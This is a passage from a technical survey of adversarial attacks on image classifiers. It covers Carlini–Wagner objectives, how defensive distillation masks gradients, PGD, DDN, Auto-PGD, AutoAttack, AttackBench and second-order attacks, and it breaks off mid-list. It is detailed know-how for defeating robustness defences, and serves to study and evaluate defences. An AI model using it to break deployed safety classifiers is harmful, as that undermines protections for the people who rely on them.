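Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, but their figures support this only among the four that always succeeded. The three built directly on probabilities failed about half the time, and at least three quarters of the time on the hardest target for each image. The average perturbation lengths for these three cover only the successes, which were presumably the easier cases.

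Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by how much the slope of f changes during the search. At the original image, the first step makes no progress unless c is larger than 1 divided by the length of f's gradient. For the weaker objectives, that length was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large at the end, where it overwhelms the distance term. Objectives based on logits work better because logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version.

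The final attack uses the logit difference, with an adjustable floor:

f(x′) = max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, moving the input past the decision boundary does not improve the attack's objective. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, so the model misclassifies the input more confidently.

The floor also makes the exact value of c matter less, as the two-input network from the first section shows. Its score at (1, 1) is 1, and the nearest point of class B is 0.196 away. If we treat the score as the logit difference and ignore the box, the best perturbation stops short of the boundary for any c below 1/13 and ends exactly on it for any c above 1/13. Cross-entropy has no such floor, so in the earlier table for this network, the perturbation kept getting longer as cross-entropy was given more weight, reaching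 0.855.

The choice of c matters more for a deep network, because a large c still makes the first steps too greedy. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the result was within 5% of the best they found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

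### Removing the box and choosing Adam

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner replace each one with a function of a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays in range whatever w is. Any standard optimiser can therefore search over w without constraints. But a pixel with value v changes at a rate of only 2v(1 − v) per unit of w. This rate is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.02 for a value of 0.99, and zero for pure black or white, so the implementation has to keep starting values slightly inside the range.

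They compared the tanh substitution with two simpler ways of keeping pixels in range, both using the logit difference. Clipping the pixels after every step gave perturbations with an average L2 length of 3.41, slightly shorter than the 3.47 for tanh. Putting the clipping inside the objective gave 4.11, because a pixel that had gone far out of range no longer had a gradient to bring it back.

They tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam as optimisers. Adam keeps running averages of each component's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a component with a small gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases it came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps, so most of the 10,000 steps brought little improvement. The comparison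 did not include L-BFGS, so it does not show that Adam beats L-BFGS on the same objective.

Gradient descent did poorly when the L-infinity norm itself was the penalty. The norm depends only on the largest component, so reducing that one let another grow, and the search oscillated between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every component above a threshold τ and lowered τ by 10% each time all components fell below it. The gain over the iterative sign attack was small. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the average L-infinity size was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the sign attack.

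### Defensive distillation and the hidden gradient

A defence called defensive distillation shows how much the objective matters. Papernot and colleagues had reported that it cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%. It works as follows:

1. Train a network whose softmax divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. A typical value is 100.
2. Run the network on the training images and record its probabilities.
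3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again with temperature T.
4. Set T to 1 and use the second network.

During step 3, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual, to make up for the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When step 4 removes the division, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1.

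We can imitate this on the two-input network by multiplying its score by 100. At (1, 1) the score becomes 100, and the probability of class A differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic the probability rounds to exactly 1, so the loss for class A and its gradient are both zero. A sign attack then leaves the input unchanged, since the sign of zero is zero. The decision boundary hasn't moved, so the nearest adversarial example is still 0.196 away. The gradient of the score itself is (−100, −500), in the same direction as before.

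In exact arithmetic, the loss for a target class, −log p_t, should keep its slope however small p_t is. But software that computes the probability before taking its logarithm loses that slope once p_t rounds to zero. This is why L-BFGS stopped without making progress on distilled networks. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it the logit-based objective, so the problem was the loss, not the optimiser. They found that dividing the logits by T before computing the loss also fixed L-BFGS, but not the fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.

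Their own attacks succeeded on every image tested against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, under all three norms. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 length of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They describe this as almost no added protection, although the CIFAR-10 perturbations were nearly twice as long. Even that increase is far from the near-immunity that the earlier attack had suggested.

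Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) showed in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* that gradient masking also occurs in networks trained without any defence. They attacked such networks with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. When an attack failed, they tried again with the loss for the second most likely class, which is large enough to have a usable gradient. This lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a multi-step attack from 6.26% to 0.10%, and a TinyImageNet network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 19.78% to 3.36%. The baseline multi-step attack had as many random starts as the corrected one had attempts, so extra computation does not explain the multi-step attack's improvement.

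### Projected gradient descent with random starts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, went back to a fixed limit on perturbation size, which needs no penalty constant. They wanted an attack strong enough to train against, so that they could find weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. They approximated that highest loss for each image with projected gradient descent (PGD). Under L-infinity, PGD is the basic iterative method with a random starting point within ε of the original image. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which moves each new point back into the allowed region. If there is enough compute, the attack restarts from other random points and keeps the best result.

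Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order methods, which use only gradients. They conjecture that no attack based on the gradient of the loss will find much higher losses than PGD does. To test this, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the region. They concluded that if much higher maxima exist, gradient methods have trouble finding them.

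Their results on an adversarially trained MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, suggest some caution.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

About 4% of the images were still classified correctly after a single 40-step run but not after the longest search. Even when the losses from different starts are close, a small difference can decide whether an image crosses the decision boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

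Too few steps can also make one network look more robust than another. Lee and Chandrakasan compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with very strong weight decay to one trained without it. After 5 steps of PGD, the first network's accuracy was 7.11% and the second's was 0.12%. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy had also fallen below 0.1%.

### DDN: the shortest perturbation without a penalty

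PGD does not look for the smallest perturbation, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a separate search over c to find it. That search is long because the best c varies widely. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, a factor of about 65,000.

Their attack, DDN, removes the penalty and sets the length of the perturbation directly. It starts from the original image with a trial length ε of 1 and repeats these steps:

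1. Compute the loss gradient at the current image, scale it to length α and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image is already adversarial, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

The gradient therefore affects only the perturbation's direction, while the yes-or-no test in step 2 controls its length. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. At the end, the attack returns the shortest adversarial perturbation it found.

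On the two-input network, without the box, the direction is right from the first step and only the length needs adjusting. The length rises to 1.05, then shrinks to 0.2034 at step 33. The next reduction moves the input back into class A. After that, the input alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of steps shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. By step 61, the shortest adversarial perturbation found has length 0.1964, and the true minimum is 0.1961.

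Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Each cell in the middle columns gives the number of gradients per image and the mean L2 length.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Total time on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 values of c | 54,007; 1.396 | 36,009; 0.154 | 21,309; 0.469 | 35.5 hours |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1 value of c | 100; 1.592 | 91; 0.173 | 48; 0.986 | 4.8 minutes |
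| DeepFool | 98; 1.969 | 25; 0.180 | 41; 0.380 | not given |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100; 1.456 | 100; 0.150 | 100; 0.383 | 9.9 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000; 1.424 | 1,000; 0.148 | 1,000; 0.362 | 99 minutes |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 5% of the full Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. Ten times as many steps shortened the perturbations by only 2% to 6%.

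DeepFool did surprisingly well on ImageNet, where its median perturbation length was 0.266, compared with 0.319 for DDN with 1,000 steps, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. On a network of the same type, Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean of 0.91 for their own version of DeepFool and 0.32 for their attack. Rony and colleagues found the reverse, with DeepFool ahead of the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the ranking may depend on the implementation and set-up as much as on the method. DeepFool was much less reliable on MNIST, where it failed on a quarter of the images. On the MNIST network that Mądry's group had published, its perturbations were on average 2.7 times as long as DDN's.

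### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

PGD still requires the user to choose the step size α. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes. At every useful step size, the loss tended to level off early and below the best value they could reach. Once the loss levels off, adding steps does little good.

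Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region, and shortens it when progress slows. It also uses momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check.

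After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. The user chooses only the total number of steps, and a longer run spends more time exploring before it settles.

Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. The logit difference still depends on the scale of the logits, so they divided it by another difference to cancel the scale. The result is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

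DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 10, 8 and 5, and the first belongs to the correct class, the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as distillation roughly does, leaves it at −0.4. The loss becomes positive when the network misclassifies the input.

They compared Auto-PGD with the best general setting of ordinary PGD on 43 defended networks. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

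| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The automatic step size lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, and its main benefit is that the user doesn't have to search for α. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered accuracy by four or five points.

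### How far PGD represents other gradient attacks

The claim of universality holds up well against these later attacks for the networks and norm on which Mądry's group based it. By combining four attacks, Croce and Hein reduced the reported L-infinity accuracy of the group's CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of its MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.50%. The best single attack on the MNIST network was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, so its result does not contradict a claim about gradient methods.

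Under L2, the same MNIST network was much less robust than tests with PGD had indicated. Mądry and colleagues wrote that it had "quite good accuracy" even against L2 perturbations of length 4.5. When Rony and colleagues attacked the published network with DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy fell to 38.6% at a length of 2.0. All three are first-order attacks, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples that other gradient methods could find.

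Other defences produced even larger gaps. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR. Both attacks used the gradient of the same network, the same step rule and 100 steps per run, although the targeted attack made nine runs, one for each wrong class. The conjecture can therefore be relied on only for a given loss. PGD may raise the cross-entropy about as much as any gradient method can and still miss nearby misclassified inputs, because the cross-entropy is flat where the attack starts.

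Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The loss levelled off before the last step, but the average curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different accuracies under attack, so a plateau alone didn't show how robust a network was. The networks differed more clearly in the step at which the prediction first changed.

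Croce and Hein responded by combining four attacks in a package called AutoAttack: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper for 48 of 49 networks from published defences, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

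Researchers still use both PGD and AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network because its settings are fixed and its attacks are diverse.

### AttackBench: the same limit for every attack

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the conditions for comparing it with older ones. In the 2025 version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations under a common limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran only untargeted attacks, against five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The benchmark repeats each fixed-budget attack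 with different values of ε to find the smallest that works.

It then scores each attack against the shortest perturbation that any of them found for each image. Let ε0 be the longest of these shortest perturbations for a given network. If we count a failure, or any perturbation longer than ε0, as having length ε0, the score works out as

score = average of (ε0 − attack's length) / average of (ε0 − shortest known length),

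with both averages taken over the images that the network classifies correctly. An attack that always matches the shortest known perturbation scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε0 scores 0%. Averaging over networks gives the final score.

The score is more lenient than it looks. Suppose the shortest known perturbation is 0.1 for almost every image but 1.0 for the hardest one. An attack whose perturbations are all twice as long as the shortest known ones would still score about 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The shortest known perturbation may also be longer than the true minimum.

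The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Attack | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 999 | 999 |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 998 | 998 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
| L2 | Auto-PGD, targeted | 92.2% | 522 | 482 |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| L-infinity | Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |

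Targeted Auto-PGD led narrowly under L-infinity, with 97.6%, and DDN also came first under L2 on ImageNet. Nearly all the leading attacks discard the gradient's length and set the step length separately, and those in first place all change their step size during the run. Only some use Adam or momentum, which agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the choice of first-order optimiser had little effect on the final quality. The basic iterative method came within three points of the best L-infinity attack, so taking many steps accounts for much of the attacks' strength.

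The Carlini–Wagner attack did less well under this limit, a small fraction of the 400,000 passes in its original tests. The published L2 scores for its best implementation average 81.8% across the five CIFAR-10 networks, and those for its worst average 64.8%.

AttackBench does not include L-BFGS, so it shows which first-order attacks make the best use of 2,000 passes, but not whether L-BFGS would do worse with the same limit and a logit-based objective. The clearest evidence against L-BFGS is still the 2015 DeepFool comparison, in which it was slower and found slightly larger perturbations.

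Differences between implementations were sometimes larger than differences between methods. On CIFAR-10 under L1, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART makes five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the search reached smaller values of ε. On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L-infinity, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code used the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used the DLR loss.

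## 2018 onwards: attacks that use curvature

The long searches in the previous section used only gradients. From 2018, several groups added second derivatives, hoping to break adversarially trained networks or to cause a misclassification in fewer steps.

### Where the gradient almost vanishes

In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue for using curvature in attacks. Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss around each training image. When they ran PGD on MNIST networks, the input gradients were much smaller on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one. By a second-order Taylor expansion, adding a perturbation δ to an image x changes the loss by approximately g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the input at x. If g is close to zero, only the second term matters. Under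 an L2 limit, the best δ then lies along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the loss curves upwards most.

Suppose the loss at x has gradient g = (0.01, 0) and a diagonal Hessian H with entries 0 and 4. A step of length 1 along the gradient raises the loss by 0.01, while a step of the same length along the second axis raises it by 2. An attack that starts exactly at x and follows the gradient never moves along the second axis. But if a random start shifts the second component by 0.1, the gradient there is (0.01, 0.4), which points almost entirely along the second axis. PGD with random starts therefore benefits from curvature without computing it.

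### How little a ReLU network curves

The case against curvature starts from the shape of the network. With ReLU units, each logit is a linear function of the input until some unit switches on or off, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The loss still curves, but only because of the softmax and the logarithm applied to the logits. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, derive the result:

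H = Jᵀ·(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)·J

Here p is the list of class probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, and each row of J is the input gradient of one logit. The formula implies that H has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank, the number of independent directions in which the loss curves, is at most the number of classes. The limit is one lower still because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 components and ten possible classes, the loss therefore curves in at most nine directions.

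The loss gradient is also a combination of the rows of J. Curvature can therefore change the weight of each logit's gradient, but it cannot add a direction outside the space those gradients span. For ten classes, an attacker can compute the whole Hessian with only one forward pass and ten backward passes, one for each row of J.

On the two-input network from the first section, the Hessian of the logistic loss at (1, 1) is 0.197 times the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (5, 25). The loss curves only along (1, 5), which is the direction of its gradient, so the second derivatives don't help choose a direction.

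The loss can be non-convex even without negative eigenvalues, because the proof leaves out the points where a unit switches, and the slope can drop abruptly there. Those switches cause many of the failures of gradient attacks, but the exact Hessian does not capture them. The proof also does not cover smooth activations or attention in transformers.

### Multiplying by a Hessian without storing it

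Most second-order attacks need only the product of H and some vector v. One way to get it is to compare two gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇loss(x + ηv) − ∇loss(x)) / η

If the attacker already has the gradient at x, each product takes one more gradient, or about two forward passes. The small number η has to suit the network. At (0.4, 0.4) on the two-input network, the score's gradient is (2, −2) and its exact Hessian is zero. With v = (1, 1) and η = 0.05, the second unit stays off, so the formula also gives zero. With η = 0.2, the unit switches on, the gradient becomes (−1, −5) and the formula gives (−15, −15). Here the rough difference is more useful to an attacker than the exact derivative, because it shows that the score will start to fall if both inputs rise, which the sign attack missed from the same point.

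Double backpropagation gives the exact Hessian-vector product. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and backpropagates through that calculation. This adds computation equivalent to roughly two forward passes, on top of the two needed for the gradient. It also needs more memory, because the program has to keep intermediate values from both the forward and backward passes.

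Two standard procedures build on these products:

- Power iteration finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute terms. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. If H has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, one multiplication turns (1, 1) into (1, 100), which is within 0.6 degrees of the answer. Convergence is slower when the top eigenvalues are close together.
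- Conjugate gradients solves Hp = g, using one product per iteration. In exact arithmetic it needs no more iterations than H has distinct nonzero eigenvalues, so nine are enough for a ReLU network with ten classes. It relies on H having no negative eigenvalues.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar "Hessian-free" Newton method for training, where the variables are millions or billions of weights.

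### Dividing the gradient by the curvature

Yao's group used conjugate gradients to compute H⁻¹g, the gradient g divided by the curvature H. One of their attacks moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of H⁻¹g, and another moves along H⁻¹g itself up to an L2 limit. The group compared each with the same attack using the plain gradient. On MNIST, ε (the L-infinity limit) was 0.1 and the L2 limit was 2.8. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.02 and 1.2. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

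| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| Sign of the gradient | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| Sign of H⁻¹g | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| Gradient, L2 | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| H⁻¹g, L2 | 33.21% | 22.93% |

In Yao and colleagues' results, the second-order attacks are weaker on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the paper describes them as looking good on MNIST and weaker in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. Training on second-order examples also gave less protection on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the five attacks, accuracy was 49.71% after training on the sign of H⁻¹g and 62.51% after training on the sign of the gradient.

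They offered two explanations: the low rank of H causes numerical trouble for the solver, and the attack should aim for the decision boundary instead of simply raising the loss. They also found that input curvature was a poor guide to robustness. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in training batch size. The one with less than half the other's peak curvature on test images kept 12.94% accuracy under attack, compared with 31.23% for the other.

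Dividing by the curvature is also wrong for an attack that raises the loss. Newton's method does this to reach a minimum, where strongly curved directions call for short steps, but an attack should favour those directions. For the earlier valley function, ½(x1² + 100·x2²), the gradient at the point (1, 0.01) is (1, 1). A step of length 1 along the gradient raises the function by 26.7, and the best step of that length raises it by 51.0. A step of the same length along H⁻¹g, which is (1, 0.01), raises it by only 1.5.

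*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports strong results with the same direction, H⁻¹g. The attack approximates it by a combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on, which span a Krylov subspace. The GMRES solver picks the combination and adds vectors until the remaining error falls below a tolerance. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 trained on PGD examples kept 42.86% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack and 38.19% under the Krylov attack. On 100 ImageNet classes, the corresponding figures were 55.37%, 48.66% and 40.31%.

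The attack needs fewer than four iterations, compared with 7 or 20 for PGD, but each iteration takes far more computation. At the tolerances the paper recommends, GMRES takes 65 to 117 products per iteration on CIFAR-10 and 746 to 1,324 on ImageNet, and each product needs a forward and a backward pass. Four iterations on CIFAR-10 take roughly 260 to 470 gradients, which is 13 to 23 times as many as 20-step PGD but fewer than the 1,000 or more that AutoAttack uses on an image it fails to break.

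These counts are hard to reconcile with a Hessian of rank nine, which should need only nine products. Rounding may explain the excess. The paper advises an η of at most 0.00001, and at that limit a unit vector with 3,072 components moves a typical pixel by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Near a pixel value of 0.5, 32-bit numbers are up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding noticeably distorts the shift. Many of the later products may therefore be mostly noise.

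The MNIST results also raise doubt. Qian and colleagues report that a one-step sign attack of 8/255, or 0.03, cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.07%. In the tests by Yao's group, a sign attack three times as large left accuracy at 60%. The networks differed, but the gap is so wide that the Krylov attack's apparent lead over AutoAttack needs an independent test with equal numbers of passes.

### Following the curvature upwards

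The eigenvector attack by Li and colleagues avoids the division. It takes the gradient at x + d, where d is small random noise. This gradient is approximately g + Hd, so when g is close to zero, it amounts to one step of power iteration. To reduce randomness, the attack averages over many draws of d, then takes a PGD step in the averaged direction.

The averaging undermines the explanation. Because d and −d are equally likely, the Hd terms cancel, and for a quadratic loss the average is exactly the ordinary gradient. With enough draws, the attack follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss instead of searching for the top eigenvector. The smoothing can help it cross flat patches and kinks.

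The attack exposed a weakness. An MNIST network that Li's group trained against L-infinity perturbations had 92.8% accuracy under L2 PGD with a limit of 4.0, but 0.0% under the new attack. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 3.2%. When the attack used the same norm as the training, its advantage was about one percentage point. In another test, with an L2 limit of 2.0, the attack left 41.04% accuracy. The first-order attacks described earlier had left Mądry's published network with similar accuracy at that limit, so finding the weakness does not require curvature.

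Li's group saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that adversarial training flattens the loss less thoroughly on that dataset. Qian's group later ran the eigenvector attack on their PGD-trained ResNet18 and measured 40.32% accuracy, 2.5 points lower than under PGD.

Lee and Chandrakasan used curvature only to choose where PGD starts. They subtract the gradient at x from the gradient at a nearby random point, which isolates Hd, the product of the Hessian and the random displacement, and start PGD in that direction. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions is mostly unrelated to the classes, but for a ReLU network, multiplying it by H once gives a vector in the space spanned by the logit gradients. Their second method makes a single BFGS update and steps in the resulting direction, using the perturbation limit as the step length instead of doing a line search.

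Either start takes two extra backward passes, so they gave PGD the same total. On the CIFAR-10 network with very strong weight decay, five backward passes left the following accuracy:

| Use of the five passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random start, 5 PGD steps | 7.11% |
| Eigenvector start, 3 PGD steps | 4.82% |
| BFGS start, 3 PGD steps | 3.60% |

The comparison is fair, and the attack that used curvature did better. The advantage matters only when the attacker is limited to a few passes, because a long run of plain PGD reduces this network's accuracy to almost zero. The eigenvector start hardly helped the examples transfer, changing accuracy by less than one percentage point when the attacker used another network as a surrogate.

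### Curvature in the logits

A trust-region method limits each step to a region where its approximation has recently proved accurate. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, apply this to the gap between the original class's logit and that of another class, usually the one whose boundary seems nearest:

1. Approximate the gap by a linear or quadratic function, and find the step within the current radius that should reduce it most.
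2. Take the step, and divide the actual change in the gap by the predicted change.
3. Enlarge the radius if the ratio is above 0.9, and shrink it if the ratio is below 0.5.
4. Repeat until the class changes.

On a ReLU network the Hessian of the gap is zero, so the attack drops the quadratic term. The ratio in step 2 still measures how far the network departs from a straight line, and it takes no extra computation because the next step already needs that forward pass.

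The paper's best-known result, a speed-up of up to 37.5 times over the Carlini–Wagner attack, came from this first-order version, which uses no second derivatives. The largest speed-up was on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, where the average L2 perturbation was 0.12% of the image's length, compared with 0.16% for Carlini–Wagner. On ResNet-50, the first-order version took 1.02 seconds per image, compared with 27.04 for Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool was faster still, but its largest perturbations were usually longer than those of the first-order version.

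To test the quadratic term, Yao and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, a variant of AlexNet and a fully connected network. Both used Swish, a smooth, curved activation function. The team fixed the radius at 1 and recorded the accuracy after each step.

| Network and attack | 1 step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first-order | 51.51% | 28.17% | 12.45% | 5.53% | 2.61% | 0.46% |
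| AlexNet, second-order | 50.96% | 26.97% | 10.73% | 4.11% | 1.79% | 0.44% |
| Fully connected, first-order | 47.63% | 33.70% | 22.24% | 13.76% | 8.13% | 0.27% |
| Fully connected, second-order | 47.84% | 33.37% | 21.49% | 13.30% | 7.39% | 0.20% |

The quadratic term lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Another first-order step lowered it more on both networks, at every step count from one to nine. After three steps on AlexNet, for example, adding the quadratic term reduced accuracy from 12.45% to 10.73%, while a fourth first-order step reduced it to 5.53%. The second-order step also takes much more computation, because it uses a series of Hessian-vector products to find the best move within the radius.

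*TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes the full Hessian of a class's logit or probability, which has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The networks it attacks have a sigmoid layer before the softmax, so the logits curve as the input changes. The attack optimises the quadratic approximation within a limit on the perturbation's size, raising this limit from 0.5 in steps of 0.1 until the predicted class changes.

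On 300 images from each dataset, with random target classes, Qian and colleagues' attack produced average L2 perturbations of 1.84 on MNIST and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.21 and 0.75 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. This is weak evidence that using curvature helps, because they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with its constant c fixed at 1, without the binary search that normally shortens its perturbations. They also report average L-infinity perturbations of 2.32 and 2.10 for their own attack, which is impossible if pixels stay between 0 and 1.

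To avoid the Hessian, the paper also offers a Gauss–Newton version, which replaces H with g·gᵀ, where g is now the gradient of the class's output f. That matrix has rank one and no inverse, so the method needs a small multiple μ of the identity matrix added to it. The step then simplifies to

−f·g / (‖g‖² + μ).

As μ approaches zero, this becomes the zero-finding Newton–Raphson step that DeepFool uses. The Gauss–Newton attack is therefore a first-order method and does not need to build or invert a matrix. Qian's group say it does not find closer examples than using the full Hessian does. They used it to turn all-black and all-white images into inputs that the network classifies as digits.

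### BFGS on a few pixels

LP-BFGS, the limited-pixel attack by Zhang and colleagues, ranks every colour value in the photograph by its influence on the network's answer. It measures influence by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the photograph, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two images. It then runs full BFGS on only the top k values. With k = 1,000, the inverse-Hessian estimate takes 4 MB.

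The paper also compares BFGS and Adam on the same logit-based objective, which neither Carlini and Wagner nor AttackBench does. Both optimisers changed the same values, with the same constant c and limit of 200 iterations. The table gives the success rate on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, followed by the average L2 length.

| Values changed | BFGS, logit loss | Adam, logit loss | BFGS, cross-entropy |
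|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.63%; 1.34 | 22.32%; 0.93 | 24.46%; 2.68 |
| 400 | 76.26%; 2.59 | 85.06%; 1.77 | 89.31%; 8.38 |
| 1,000 | 83.87%; 2.69 | 96.17%; 1.86 | 97.60%; 12.75 |

With the same loss, Adam found shorter perturbations throughout and succeeded more often when the attack could change 400 or 1,000 values. BFGS had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10 when it could change only 20 values. BFGS then succeeded on 59.58% of the images for a ResNet-20, compared with 55.46% for Adam, but its perturbations were again longer.

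With 1,000 values on ImageNet, BFGS had a higher success rate than Adam only after Zhang's group switched its loss to cross-entropy. Its perturbations were then almost seven times as long as Adam's, and it took about four times as long to run. The group did not run Adam with cross-entropy, so the higher success rate may come from the loss and not the optimiser. The tests show that a better estimate of curvature is not enough by itself to beat Adam, but they used full BFGS on a small set of values, so L-BFGS might perform differently on a whole image.

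### Curvature from gradients already computed

Second-order information was most clearly worth the extra computation in Lee and Chandrakasan's test, where it took two passes and improved the rest of the attack. Attacks that solved for a new second-order step at every iteration either did worse than plain gradients or gained less than they would have from using the same passes for more gradient steps. The Krylov attack is the possible exception, if its results hold up.

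Work from 2026 looks for cheaper ways to obtain curvature. *SORA* (2026) brings it into fast adversarial training, which makes each training example in one step or a few. For each batch of images, the method:

1. adds random noise within the perturbation limit and computes the input gradient;
2. moves the images, drawing a random step size for each component;
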